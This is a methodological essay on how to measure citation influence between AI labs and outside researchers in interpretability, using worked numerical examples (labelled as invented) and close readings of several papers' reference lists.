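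3. **Check the institution labels.** Look up every lab and outside group by name in the database, then compare the labels on a sample of papers with the printed bylines. Save the data and note the date of the download, because *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* warns that figures for the same year can change from one extraction to the next.

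4. **Sample for missed references.** Take perhaps 40 lab papers and 40 outside papers, and compare their printed reference lists with the database. Work out separately what fraction of the references to lab work and to outside work the database has kept. Dividing the recorded counts by these fractions gives a rough correction. In the invented example above, the database kept 4 of 10 references to the lab and 27 of 30 to others, and 4/0.4 and 27/0.9 recover the true 10 and 30. If the database also contains references that aren't in the printed lists, remove that proportion first. The size of the sample depends on the number of papers more than the number of references, since a paper whose list is missing loses all of them together.

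5. **Report coverage separately for labs and outsiders.** "The database contains 85% of the papers" could mean 85% of each group, or 50% of one and 95% of the other. For labs, the company's own publication page gives a list to check against, even if an incomplete one. Outsiders have no such page, but two lists compiled separately allow an estimate. If one has 200 papers, the other has 150 and 100 are on both, the total is about 200 × 150 / 100 = 300. The real number is probably higher, because well-known papers tend to get onto both lists.

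## Counting citations in both directions

Once the papers are sorted into lab, outside and mixed, counting the references between the groups is simple. Choosing what to compare the counts with is harder, because the same references can appear to show that outsiders follow labs, that labs rely on outsiders, or that labs mostly cite one another, depending on the comparison.

In an invented example, a corpus contains 100 lab papers, 900 outside papers and, for now, no mixed ones. Each paper cites an average of 20 others in the corpus. Citations of anything else, such as general machine-learning papers, don't count.

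| Citing papers | References to lab work | References to outside work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 lab papers | 900 | 1,100 | 2,000 |
| 900 outside papers | 5,400 | 12,600 | 18,000 |
| All papers | 6,300 | 13,700 | 20,000 |

### Totals, rates and expected shares

Outsiders cite lab work 5,400 times, and labs cite outside work 1,100 times. These totals answer the question of whose work turns up more often in the other group's papers. They may look unfair, because outsiders make nine times as many references. But only a tenth of the papers they could cite come from labs, and the two effects cancel. If nobody cared who wrote a paper, outsiders would cite lab work 18,000 × 0.1 = 1,800 times, and labs would cite outside work 2,000 × 0.9 = 1,800 times. (The totals would differ if one group wrote longer reference lists.)

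The order reverses when we count per citing paper. The average lab paper makes 11 references to outside work, and the average outside paper makes 6 to lab work. These averages measure dependence, meaning how much of what an author cites comes from the other side. They should matter to a funder of university research, since more than half of a lab paper's references go to outside work. They are a poor guide to preference, though, because with no preference they would be 18 and 2.

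The remaining comparison divides each side's share of the other's references by its share of the papers, to see whether each side is cited more or less than the supply of papers predicts. Lab work makes up 10% of the papers and gets 30% of outsiders' references, so outsiders cite it at 3 times its expected share. Outside work makes up 90% of the papers and gets 55% of labs' references, so labs cite it at about 0.6 times its expected share.

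The two ratios have different maximums. If each group cited only the other's work, the ratio would be 100/90, or about 1.1, for labs and 10 for outsiders. Comparing how often each group cites lab papers is easier. In the example, outsiders cite them at 3 times their share and labs at 4.5 times, so both groups favour lab work, and labs cite it at 1.5 times the rate outsiders do.

In a real corpus, mixed papers add a third row and a third column, with their own expected share. Counting them first as lab papers and then as outside papers gives a range for each ratio.

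### Papers that existed at the time

The 10% figure assumes that any paper could cite any other, but a paper from 2022 couldn't cite one from 2025. The expected share should be calculated from the papers that were already public when the citing paper appeared. If a paper has r references and L of the N earlier papers came from labs, its expected number of references to lab work is r × L/N. The expected total is the sum of this number over all the citing papers.

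Suppose an outside paper from 2022 makes 10 references when labs had written 20 of the 400 papers in the corpus. Its expected number of lab citations is 0.5. An outside paper from 2025 makes 20 references when labs had written 90 of 900, so its expected number is 2. If the two papers together cite lab work 6 times, the ratio of actual to expected citations is 6/2.5, or 2.4. Using the 2025 share of 10% for both papers would give 6/3, or 2. When the labs' share of papers is growing, ignoring dates understates how strongly outsiders favour lab work.

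Authors also tend to cite recent papers. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* found that AI papers cite work from two years earlier more than work of any other age. If lab papers are newer on average than outside ones, they will gain citations for that reason alone. Grouping references by the age of the cited paper, then comparing each group with the papers of that age, corrects for this. Each paper's age should be counted from its earliest public version, since a conference paper may have been online as a preprint for most of a year.

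Ratios should also be calculated for each year, since an average over a decade can hide a change of direction. *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* found that the share of references to academic work in language-technology papers from 2000 to 2022 rose until 2012, then began to fall as industry's share grew. In every period, academic, industry and joint papers all gave more than half of their references to academic work. But these shares are not adjusted for how many papers each group writes, and academics write most of them, so even a share above half could be lower than expected.

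### Self-citations and topics

Authors cite their own earlier papers, and such references say nothing about influence between groups. They nearly always stay inside a group, so they make both groups look more closed than they are. Suppose a fifth of all references in the invented corpus are self-citations, 400 by lab authors and 3,600 by outsiders, all within their own group. Without them, labs give 1,100 of 1,600 references to outside work, and the ratio rises from 0.61 to 0.76. Outsiders give 5,400 of 14,400 to lab work, and the ratio rises from 3 to 3.75. (Strictly, each author's own papers should also come out of the pool of papers they could cite, but this changes little.)

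A narrow definition of self-citation requires a shared author. A wider one also covers colleagues at the same organisation. The choice could matter a lot for labs, because few companies do this work and each has a large team. Most lab-to-lab references may be Anthropic staff citing other Anthropic staff, and only the remaining references show how much labs draw on their competitors. The wider definition needs to apply to universities and nonprofits too, or the correction will favour labs. It is best to report the ratios with no exclusions, and again with self-citations excluded under each definition.

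Groups can also cite themselves more often because they study different subjects, rather than out of loyalty. *How Does Research Evolve?* (2026) found that researchers in language processing, machine learning and computer vision cited their own communities 2.1 to 2.7 times as often as if they had chosen papers at random. Much of this is probably due to the papers' subjects. Something similar could happen within interpretability if labs concentrate on a few methods.

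Suppose that 80 of the 100 lab papers and 120 of the outside papers are about sparse autoencoders. Labs have written 40% of the papers on that topic and only 2.5% (20 of 800) of the rest. If we calculate the expected share only from papers on the citing paper's own topic, the expected number of lab references to outside work falls from 1,800 to 1,350. The labs' ratio rises from 0.61 to 0.81, so topic choice accounts for about half of their apparent neglect of outside work. The expected number of outside references to lab work is also 1,350, and the outsiders' ratio rises from 3 to 4.

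Matching by topic can hide some of a lab's influence. If a lab's paper drew outsiders into sparse autoencoders, that move is itself a form of influence, and a comparison within the topic leaves it out. The unmatched ratio includes it but mixes it with ordinary differences in subject, so both ratios are worth reporting. The topics should come from titles and abstracts, because topics built from citation links would assume the pattern being measured.

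### Shuffled citations

A ratio above 1 could be due to chance, especially in a small corpus. A common check is to shuffle the citations at random many times, recompute the ratio each time, and compare the real ratio with the results. The difference is often given as a z-score, which is the real ratio minus the average shuffled ratio, divided by the standard deviation of the shuffled ratios.

The result depends on what the shuffle keeps fixed. The simplest shuffle reassigns each reference to a random paper that was already public. On average, this reproduces the expected share, and it also measures how much the count varies by chance. It treats famous and obscure papers as equally likely to be cited.

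Another kind of randomization swaps the targets of two references. If paper A cites X and paper B cites Y, then after the swap A cites Y and B cites X. Every paper still makes as many references and receives as many citations as before. *Defining and identifying Sleeping Beauties in science* (2015) did this to the citations among physics papers, with 50 swaps for each citation in the network, but the swaps did not preserve the timing of the citations.

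In *Randomizing growing networks with a time-respecting null model*, Ren, Mariani and colleagues (2017) shuffled the citations in the Physical Review journals without regard to dates, and 32% of the shuffled citations pointed to papers that didn't exist yet. They then cut the history into 100 short periods and shuffled only within each one, so that every paper kept the number of citations it received in that period. With too few periods, impossible citations return, and with too many there is nothing left to shuffle, because a period that contains a single citation can only reproduce it. For interpretability, whole years would be too long. Outsiders were running Anthropic's Jacobian lens four days after its release in July 2026, and a shuffle within 2026 could have papers from February citing it. Periods of a month or a quarter seem more sensible.

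Swapping targets gives a very different result from the expected share. In the invented corpus, lab work receives 6,300 of the 20,000 references, or 31.5%. If every paper kept its citation count but citing authors showed no preference between lab and outside work, outsiders would cite lab work 18,000 × 0.315 = 5,670 times. They actually cite it 5,400 times, a ratio of 0.95, compared with 3 using the expected share. Labs would cite outside work 1,370 times but actually cite it 1,100 times, a ratio of 0.8.

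Both counts fall short by 270 because, with two groups and fixed totals, each time an outside paper cites outside work instead of lab work, a lab paper must cite lab work instead of outside work. So the swap test can show how far two groups keep apart, but not which way influence runs. The direction shows up in the citation totals, which the test holds fixed. A study that reported only this test would miss that a tenth of the papers receive almost a third of the citations, which is the most striking feature of the example.

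The two baselines are easy to confuse. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses 106,622 conference papers to measure whether each branch of AI cites the others more than expected. The text describes random matching that preserves each branch's totals, as in the swap test, but the formula uses each branch's share of papers. On the invented corpus, outsiders citing labs would score 0.95 under the description and 3 under the formula. Anyone using the method should state which baseline they used.

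Z-scores can also mislead. The shortfall of 270 in outsiders' citations is only 5% of the expected number, but it is almost 14 standard deviations from the shuffled average. In a corpus this large, nearly any difference will be statistically significant, so the ratio matters more than the z-score.

Another kind of shuffle keeps the citations fixed and gives the label "lab" to 100 papers drawn at random from the same years and topics. This helps when a few papers collect most of the citations. Suppose 10 lab papers account for 4,000 of the 5,400 citations from outsiders. Without those ten, outsiders make 14,000 references, and 1,400 of them, or 10%, go to the other 90 lab papers, which make up 9.1% of the remaining papers. The ratio drops from 3 to 1.1, so outsiders would be favoring those ten papers more than lab papers in general. If random labels often produce a ratio near 3 because they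 happen to fall on heavily cited papers, the original ratio is weak evidence of a general preference for lab papers.

### Testing who came first

Publication dates are the closest thing to a test of which way influence ran, because a later paper can't have influenced an earlier one unless drafts were circulating. Citation counts show that the cited paper came earlier, but not whether its idea originated there. A lab paper might popularise a technique that an outsider had posted two years before, and later papers might cite only the lab.

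One approach is to look for the earliest public description of each widely used method from the labs and from outside researchers, including in blog posts. This works well for a distinct method such as the logit lens, but it takes judgement when several groups arrive at similar versions within weeks of one another.

Software can do part of the searching. *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* converted each paper into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then looked for the closest papers from the other group in earlier and later years. For academic papers from 2009 and 2014, the most similar earlier industry papers were mostly about machine translation, which suggests that industry had worked on the topic first. But the method favours the larger group, because searching more papers makes a close match more likely. Industry papers looked more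 similar to academic ones than the reverse, which the paper attributes partly to the larger number of academic papers. A version for interpretability should search equal numbers of lab and outside papers, then check whether the later paper cites the earlier one, because similar text may only mean that two groups had the same idea.

A researcher could also track topics over time. This would mean calculating the share of each group's papers that concerns sparse autoencoders each month, then checking whether a rise among labs tends to come before or after a rise among outsiders. Labs publish few interpretability papers in any month, so these shares will be noisy. Both groups may also be reacting to something else, such as the release of an open model that makes a new kind of experiment possible, and the group that publishes faster will then seem to lead.

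### How AI research as a whole looks

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* uses an expected share to study research funded by large companies. It covers 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences, with about 1.8 million references made by AI papers and 2.3 million citations to them. Most of the analysis covers 2018 to 2022. The study groups papers by the funders they acknowledge. Industry funded 10% of them, public or nonprofit bodies funded 51%, and the rest count as unfunded.

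This method sorts papers by the funders they thank, not by employer. A university paper with a Google grant counts as industry-funded, while a paper by a company's own staff that thanks no funder would count as unfunded. The results are therefore better evidence about company funding than about company researchers.

Industry-funded papers received a median of 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with other funding and 10 for unfunded papers. The study also reports that 12% of industry-funded papers had high impact, compared with 4% and 2% for the other two groups. This second comparison is weaker because it divides each group's h-index (the largest number h such that h papers have at least h citations each) by its number of papers. An h-index normally grows more slowly than the number of papers, so this method favors the smallest group, which here is the industry-funded one.

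For its version of the expected share, the study divides the citations a type of paper receives by the number its share of papers would predict. By 2021, AI papers were citing industry-funded work more than predicted, but unfunded work had a higher ratio until 2022. That is hard to reconcile with the median citation counts, 10 for unfunded papers and 86 for industry-funded ones, unless the two results rest on different pools of papers. The calculation doesn't match papers by date.

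The study measures insularity as the share of industry-funded papers' references that go to other industry-funded work, minus the average of that share across all three types of paper. The result was 2 percentage points. The average includes the industry-funded papers themselves, so their share was about 3 points higher than that of the other two types on average.

The title claims "greater insularity" for industry-funded papers, but on this measure papers with other funding and unfunded papers favoured their own kind even more. The ranking might reverse in proportional terms, because 3 points is a large part of a small share. Even so, the evidence that industry research is insular is modest. There is clearer evidence of a trend between 2018 and 2022, when the proportion of references going to industry-funded work grew by 44% in papers with other funding, 41% in industry-funded papers and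 39% in unfunded ones.

The difference in recency is also small. Industry-funded papers cited works that were 4.79 years old on average, compared with 4.92 for papers with other funding and slightly over 5 for unfunded papers, so the gap between industry-funded and unfunded papers is roughly three months.

An earlier study, *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research*, found a stronger pattern, but part of it may come from the groups' different sizes. It reported an "industry bubble" in which industry teams cite each other far more than academic teams cite academics. It measured how far each group's citing departs from the average for all papers. The larger group contributes most to that average, so it can't depart from it by much. In the invented corpus, this measure gives labs 27 points and outsiders 3, although the swap test found the same shortfall of 270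 references in each direction. Academics wrote most of the papers in the real data, so they would probably have looked more open in any case.

Kotseruba, Papagelis and Tsotsos (2021), in *Industry and Academic Research in Computer Vision*, counted citations among 14,686 papers from five conferences between 2010 and 2019. Papers with only industry authors made up 4% of the total but received 8% of the 161,514 citations, roughly twice their share. Papers with both industry and academic authors received about their share, and academic papers slightly less. Industry papers averaged 23 citations each, compared with 10 for academic ones. Kotseruba and colleagues considered whether industry papers gained citations by releasing code, but found code for 13% of the industry papers and 17% of the academic ones.

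Kotseruba and colleagues then tested whether the habit of citing industry spreads from paper to paper, as it might if authors copied references from the papers they read. They counted how many papers citing industry work were linked by a citation to another that had already done so. Then they randomly shuffled the times at which these papers had cited industry, and averaged the results over 100 runs. The real figures were slightly higher than the shuffled ones between 2012 and 2014 and after 2017, and the team concluded that copying couldn't account for industry's advantage.

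The test was designed for social networks, where people can take up a habit at any time. A paper's references are fixed when it is published, so the shuffle assigns some papers dates before they existed. That makes the small differences hard to interpret. The test also doesn't measure whether authors cite industry papers more than expected, and the simple comparison of 4% with 8% is better for that.

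Neither the funding study nor the computer-vision study looks at interpretability separately. The funding study divides AI into five broad fields, and none of the 20 topics that Kotseruba and colleagues identified in computer vision is about explaining models. The funding study's data ends in 2022 and the computer-vision study's in 2019, both before Anthropic's 2023 results with sparse autoencoders.

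## What the reference lists of interpretability papers show

Nobody appears to have made these comparisons for interpretability papers. The closest existing dataset comes from *Mechanist* (2026), which describes an AI system for discovering how models work. Its developers built a database of about 13,000 interpretability studies for the system to search. They took most of the studies from OpenAlex, along with links to authors, institutions and cited works, and added some research blogs that academic databases leave out. Someone could sort the institutions into labs and outsiders and count the references from each group to the other. The counts would be incomplete where OpenAlex is missing affiliations or references, and the references in the blog posts would probably need collecting by hand.

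The breadth of the database would also affect how strongly outsiders appear to favor lab work. Suppose that labs wrote 300 of the 13,000 studies and that 15% of outsiders' references go to lab work. The labs' expected share is 2.3%, so outsiders cite them 6.5 times as often as expected. In a narrower corpus of 1,500 papers, 200 of them from labs, the expected share is 13.3%, and the same 15% is only 1.1 times as high. (All figures except the 13,000 are invented.) Before using the database, a researcher should therefore decide whether outsiders could realistically have cited any of the 13,000 studies.

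The direction of influence is also easy to mislabel. Ideas move from the cited paper to the citing one, so when a company's researchers cite a university paper, knowledge has moved from the university to the company. *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* measures "knowledge inflow from industry to academia" by the share of industry's citations that go to academic articles, but those citations show knowledge moving from academia to industry. Stating who cites whom avoids the problem.

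A close reading of a few reference lists shows what a full count would involve and some of what it might find. The sample consists of one lab paper, part of one university-led survey, and ten papers that another group chose to audit. Each cited work is attributed to the institution that employed its first author when it was published. Google and Facebook (now Meta) count as labs, even for papers published before they trained frontier models.

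### What the Jacobian lens borrowed

The lab paper is Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which introduced the Jacobian lens. Its related-work section explains where the parts of the method came from, and nearly all of them came from outside the labs.

The logit lens applies the model's output matrix W directly to a middle-layer state h. It often gives nonsense in early layers, because the model does not represent things there in the same way as in its last layer. The tuned lens corrects for this by training a linear map A for each layer to match the model's final prediction, so the readout is roughly WAh. Nora Belrose, then at the nonprofit EleutherAI, and her colleagues published the tuned lens in 2023.

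The Jacobian lens still uses one matrix per layer but calculates it instead of training it. Evan Hernandez, then at MIT, and his colleagues had done a similar calculation to study how a model gets from a subject to a fact about it, such as from a country to its capital. They measured how small changes in the model's internal state for the subject affect the state that encodes the answer, and averaged the measurements over a handful of examples. The averaged matrix was a good approximation of what the model does. Gurnee and colleagues instead measured the effect on the model's output and averaged over far more examples.

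They also applied their lens to the model's weights to find out what individual components read and write. Guy Dar of Tel Aviv University and his colleagues had already projected weight matrices into the vocabulary.

| Outside work | First author's employer at publication | How Gurnee and colleagues describe the connection |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | None (pseudonymous blogger) | The new lens's "overall premise is similar" |
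| Tuned lens | EleutherAI | The new lens "inherits" the idea of a linear map for each layer |
| Hernandez and colleagues | MIT | The construction "is related to" their averaged Jacobian |
| Dar and colleagues | Tel Aviv University | "An approach we adopt" for interpreting components |

A citation count would miss these differences in wording. "Inherits" and "adopt" mean that the Anthropic team took something from earlier work, while "similar" and "related to" could also describe two groups that had the same idea independently. The paper describes its new tool as a refinement of the logit lens, which removes most of the doubt about whether the team built on it. It is unclear whether the team started from the averaged Jacobian of Hernandez and colleagues or noticed the resemblance later.

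In an appendix, the team uses the lens to build attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how one internal concept leads to another. The graphs follow a format from Anthropic's earlier work, including the grouping of similar nodes. The team also traces the idea of treating a transformer as a set of linear paths to a 2021 paper by Nelson Elhage and colleagues, also at Anthropic. The lens thus came mostly from outsiders and the graphs mostly from the lab, and a single total for the paper would hide that difference. This is decent evidence that outsiders supply ideas and labs scale them up, although the lab did more than scale, since Gurnee and colleagues report that calculating the matrix instead of training it mattered a lot to their results.

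Other citations in the same section are to earlier papers with similar findings. Chris Wendler, at the Swiss university EPFL, and his colleagues had found that a model processing text in other languages passes through states that line up with English words. Urbina-Rodríguez and colleagues had found a core of middle layers that combines information in a way the surrounding layers do not, and had connected it to global workspace theory, the neuroscience theory behind the Anthropic paper's title. Gurnee and colleagues call findings like these partial observations of the structure they describe, and note that earlier researchers had different methods and motivations. These citations show that outside researchers found parts of this structure first, but not that their papers changed what Anthropic did.

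### An influence from outside the field

Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* credits a model by the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux with having "inspired much of our work". Their model is a version of global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised processes at once. None of the three is an interpretability researcher, so counting only interpretability works would leave out what may be the paper's largest outside influence.

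Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, describe several rounds of discussion with Jack Lindsey of Anthropic in late May and early June 2026, while Anthropic's paper was still changing, "partly in response to our queries". Anthropic published the paper about a month later. The influence was mutual, since Dehaene and Naccache extended their commentary to cover findings that emerged after their first draft, and set those sections in italics. A count of references would show at most that Anthropic cites their theory and that they cite Anthropic's paper.

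A full study should count references to work in other fields separately. Labs may draw more on neuroscience, linguistics or statistics than on interpretability research done elsewhere, and anyone deciding what kind of university research to fund would want to know whether they do.

The Jacobian lens has also spread outside papers. *J-Space*, a write-up on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, explains the method and reproduces a small example of it on an open model. This is evidence that outsiders are using a lab's method, but a corpus limited to papers would not include it.

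### Counts from two lists

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey mechanistic interpretability in *Understanding AI from the Inside* and ask whether understanding models makes them safer. Barez and Wu are at Oxford, so the survey is an outside paper if papers are classified by first author. But one of its 27 authors, Belinda Li, lists both MIT and Anthropic as affiliations. Counting every affiliation would also make it an Anthropic paper, while fractional authorship would give Anthropic half of 1/27, or about 0.02 of it.

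The survey's short history of the field largely serves as a related-work section. It divides naturally into two parts. The first runs from attempts in 2014 to visualise what image-recognition networks had learned to studies of the language model BERT around 2020. The second starts with Chris Olah's work on visualising features and continues through circuits to sparse autoencoders.

The other list comes from *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026), which examines whether interpretability papers state the assumptions behind their causal claims. It audits ten papers from five strands of research: circuit discovery, causal abstraction, sparse autoencoders, activation patching and probing.

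| List | Interpretability works | First author at a lab | First author outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey history, from 2014 to BERT | 18 | 1 | 17 |
| Survey history, from feature visualisation to sparse autoencoders | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| Ten audited papers | 10 | 2 | 8 |

Two works appear in both the second and third rows, so adding the rows together would count them twice. In one, Kevin Wang of the nonprofit Redwood Research and colleagues study how a small model identifies which person a sentence refers to. The other is Anthropic's 2024 paper on sparse autoencoders, by Adly Templeton and colleagues.

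The first row is weak evidence of whether anyone favoured labs, because there were few lab papers to cite for most of this period. OpenAI was founded in late 2015 and Anthropic in 2021. Barez and colleagues also write that they set out to trace the field's foundations further back than the work that became prominent after 2020. A survey with that aim will cite many university papers, whereas someone writing a methods paper about sparse autoencoders has no reason to cite work from as far back as 2014.

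Four of the nine works in the second row come from labs, but Olah is an author of all four, so it seems wrong to read them as the separate influence of three companies. They are his 2017 paper on feature visualisation from Google, his 2020 introduction to circuits from OpenAI, a 2022 paper from Anthropic on a kind of circuit called an induction head, and the Templeton paper, also from Anthropic. The lab works in the survey's history follow his moves from Google to OpenAI to Anthropic. If he had spent those years at a university, the same history might include no lab papers. It might also include fewer papers, since a university could not have given him Claude to study.

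The five outside works are the Wang paper, a study by Neel Nanda of how a small network learns modular arithmetic, two papers by Philip Quirke and colleagues on how models do arithmetic, and a paper on sparse autoencoders by Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues. Cunningham was with EleutherAI when that paper came out. He then joined Anthropic and co-authored the Templeton paper, which the survey cites in the same parenthesis. A count by first author shows one citation for each side but does not show that knowledge moved to the lab with Cunningham.

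Cunningham and colleagues posted their preprint in September 2023, three weeks before Anthropic published its first large paper on the method, by Trenton Bricken and colleagues, in early October. The printed years reverse this order, because the survey dates the Cunningham paper to 2024, when a conference published it, and the audit dates Anthropic's paper to 2023. Three weeks is too short for either group to have copied the other, so both were most likely following the same earlier ideas. Barez and colleagues point to decades of research on sparse coding and dictionary learning, which began well before any of these organisations existed.

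### How much the classification matters

If works were assigned to their first authors' current employers, labs would have six of the nine works in the second row instead of four. Nanda was independent when he published the arithmetic study and now leads a team at Google DeepMind, and Cunningham went to Anthropic. In the audited list, the labs' count would rise from two to at least three, because Arthur Conmy, who was independent when he and his colleagues published a method for finding circuits automatically, has since joined Google DeepMind.

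Moves like these are common. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* cites an analysis finding that 25% of AI researchers at five leading institutions went on to industry. Whole organisations can move too. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about a possible acquisition or partnership. If OpenAI bought the company, a careless count would treat everything Goodfire had published as lab research. The same report says that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Nick Cammarata's work at Goodfire. If that interest changes what OpenAI does, an outsider will have influenced a lab without being cited.

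Self-citations make less difference in this sample. At least four of the survey's 22 outside works were co-written by one of the survey's authors, including a paper Quirke wrote with Barez. None of the five lab works were. Leaving those four out raises the labs' share from 19% of 27 works to 22% of 23.

Both lab papers in the audited list are about sparse autoencoders, and the only other paper in that strand is by Jacob Dunefsky of Yale and colleagues. All seven papers in the other four strands have outside first authors. If the ten papers are even roughly representative, labs lead the work on sparse autoencoders, and universities and nonprofits lead the rest. But they may not be representative, because the auditors needed papers from every strand and would have produced a similar list even if half the field's research were about sparse autoencoders.

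Nanda co-authored two of the eight outside papers, including Dunefsky's, so both should be classed as mixed under the rule for fellows and mentors. That leaves two lab papers, two mixed and six outside, which puts the labs' share between 20% and 40%.

### Two mistakes in collecting references

The papers on Anthropic's site have machine-readable bibliography files, but counting the entries probably overstates how many works a paper cites. The file for the global-workspace paper runs to more than 260,000 characters and includes a textbook on statistical graphics, a paper on predicting heart-disease risk from photographs of the retina, and an article on a visual flaw in generated images. A paper about conscious access in language models is unlikely to cite these. The team seems to have reused one file from paper to paper, adding entries and seldom removing any.

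Counting the entries in the file would inflate the total and could also overstate how much the paper cites earlier work by the lab's staff, because Olah is an author of six works near the beginning of the file, including the feature-visualisation paper. Only the printed list should be counted. The file is still useful for looking up a work's details once someone has confirmed that the paper cites it. Text copied from the page can't replace the printed list either, because citation marks can disappear in copying, which makes a sentence about the logit lens look as if it has no reference.

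Even a printed reference list needs sorting. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026), which is about evaluating interpretability research by running its code, cites interpretability papers alongside works on automated science and on how coding agents reorganise software. Anyone calculating shares of citations has to remove the works on other topics first, and two people will sometimes disagree about which to remove. The list also includes an Alignment Forum post by Stefan Heimersheim and Jett Janiak about a circuit that a small model uses to complete code documentation. The entry gives a shortened web address, which would be hard to match to a database record.

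The survey by Barez and colleagues includes a diagram of the field's methods in which formally published works are orange and works without peer review are green. Researchers could start from the green entries when they look for posts and web papers missing from a study's corpus.

### What a larger sample would need

The sample has only one lab paper, and it is atypical because it introduces a new lens and so had to discuss the logit lens, which came from an outsider. A lab paper about sparse autoencoders or attribution graphs would probably credit more lab work. The sample has no papers from Google DeepMind or OpenAI. Google DeepMind could easily differ from Anthropic, since its staff write with so many outsiders. A fair sample would be drawn at random from each lab's publications, with outside papers matched by topic and date.

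Nine works are also too few to estimate the share that comes from labs. If they were a random sample of a larger literature, four lab works out of nine would be compatible with a true share anywhere from 14% to 79%.

The number of papers needed is manageable, though. If labs' true share of outsiders' references is about 30%, estimating it to within 5 percentage points 95% of the time would take about 320 independent references. But references in the same paper tend to be correlated, since someone who follows Anthropic's work closely will cite it several times. If each paper makes 20 relevant references and the correlation between them is 0.1, the number needed rises by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, to about 940 references. That is 47 outside papers, plus another 47 from labs. The correlation of 0.1 is a guess, so researchers should check it using the first dozen papers.

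At half an hour per paper, two coders could each read all 94 lists in a little over a week of full-time work. They would learn what share of references goes to each side and how authors word their credit for a method. To tell whether either share is higher than expected, they would still need a full list of the papers authors could have cited.

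## Telling a method in use from a passing mention

A reference list mixes works that the authors built on with works they only mention. The wording of Anthropic's Jacobian-lens paper separates the two fairly well, and a person could sort the citations in a hundred papers this way by hand. Several thousand papers require a faster method, even if it makes more mistakes.

### Sorting references by purpose

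Authors cite to give background, to credit a method they use, to compare results, or out of courtesy to a colleague or a likely reviewer. *Can LLMs Predict Citation Intent?* (Koloveas, Chatzopoulos and colleagues, 2025) tests software on the two datasets of hand-sorted citations that researchers use most. SciCite has about 11,000 citing sentences, sorted into background, method and comparison of results. ACL-ARC has about 2,000, all from language-processing papers, sorted into background, motivation, uses, extends, compares or contrasts, and future work.

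ACL-ARC suits a study of influence better than SciCite because its categories are finer. In SciCite, a citation of the logit lens would count as "method" whether the citing paper ran it on a new model or, like Anthropic's work on the Jacobian lens, reworked it. In ACL-ARC, the first is "uses" and the second is "extends".

Software does worse on the finer scheme, though. Koloveas and colleagues list published results by F1 score, which combines the share of a class's members a program finds with the share of its labels that are right. The best scores they list are 89 out of 100 on SciCite and 76.5 on ACL-ARC. They also tested twelve general-purpose language models small enough to run on a desktop computer. With a few examples in the prompt, the best one scored about 80 on SciCite and 62 on ACL-ARC. Extra training on the datasets raised these scores to 87 and 68.

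*Citing Less Critically* (2026) describes a similar approach, in which a language model reads the citing sentence, its neighbours, the section heading and the paper's title, then labels the citation as supporting, contrasting or mentioning. Its agreement with the majority of three human annotators had a kappa of 0.60, which is 60% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. If chance alone would produce agreement half the time, that is 80% agreement. The model isn't given the cited paper, so it can't detect when authors have copied a method they describe only as "related".

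Errors in classifying references shrink the differences a study is looking for. Suppose a program finds 80% of the references that credit a method in use, and wrongly counts 10% of the others. If 30% of outsiders' references to lab work actually credit a method in use, and 15% of labs' references to outside work do, the measured shares will be 31% and 20.5%. The true ratio of 2 to 1 becomes 1.5 to 1. Subtracting 10 percentage points from each share and dividing by 0.7 recovers the true figures, but only if the program makes the same errors on both groups. Since lab papers on company websites read differently from conference papers, it makes sense to measure the errors separately for each group.

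Semantic Scholar also marks some citations as "highly influential". The label comes from *Identifying Meaningful Citations*, in which Valenzuela, Ha and Etzioni called a citation important if the new work uses or extends the cited one. Pride (2017) found that the number of times a paper mentions a reference in its text predicts influence well. He also found that similar abstracts were among the best predictors, which contradicted Valenzuela and colleagues. But two papers can have similar abstracts by coincidence.

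Human annotators judge few references to be influential. Lemire (2017), who co-wrote an early paper on detecting influential references, quotes a review that gives proportions of 10.3%, 14.3% and 17.9% from different studies. If 18% of references to labs are influential but only 10% of references to outsiders are, counting only influential references makes the ratio of lab to outsider references almost twice what it is in the raw count.

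None of the three classification schemes has a class for courtesy, because a polite citation looks just like background and only the citing authors know why they included it. Teplitskiy and colleagues showed that thousands of authors will answer such questions about their own reference lists. A survey for interpretability could be much smaller. Each first author in the 94-paper sample proposed above could rate five references on the same scale, with an extra option for "a reviewer or colleague would have expected it".

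### How language researchers use interpretability

*From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) is the fullest study so far of who cites interpretability research and why. It looks at how that research affects natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. The study treats any paper that aims at a deeper understanding of how language systems behave or work internally as interpretability research, so mechanistic interpretability is only a small part of what it covers.

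They began with 9,248 papers from the two leading NLP conferences, ACL and EMNLP, from 2018 to 2023. They then used Semantic Scholar to add the papers these cite and those that cite them, which gave a network of 185,384 papers and 786,376 citations. The conferences sort papers by subject into tracks, and 477 of the papers were in the interpretability and analysis track. For papers published elsewhere, the team trained a classifier to predict the track from the title and abstract.

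Mosbach and colleagues calculated the chance that a randomly chosen interpretability paper has more citations than a randomly chosen paper from another track in the same year. They didn't compare averages because a few papers get most of the citations in any field. The chance was 57% against machine translation papers in 2023, where 50% would mean no difference. Only the ethics and large language model tracks did better than interpretability that year.

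Interpretability also came second, behind large language models, on betweenness centrality, which measures how often a paper lies on the shortest chain of citations between two other papers. Mosbach and colleagues take a high value to mean that a paper is essential to connecting the field. That seems too strong, since a paper can connect two distant areas even if papers in each area mention it only once, in their introductions.

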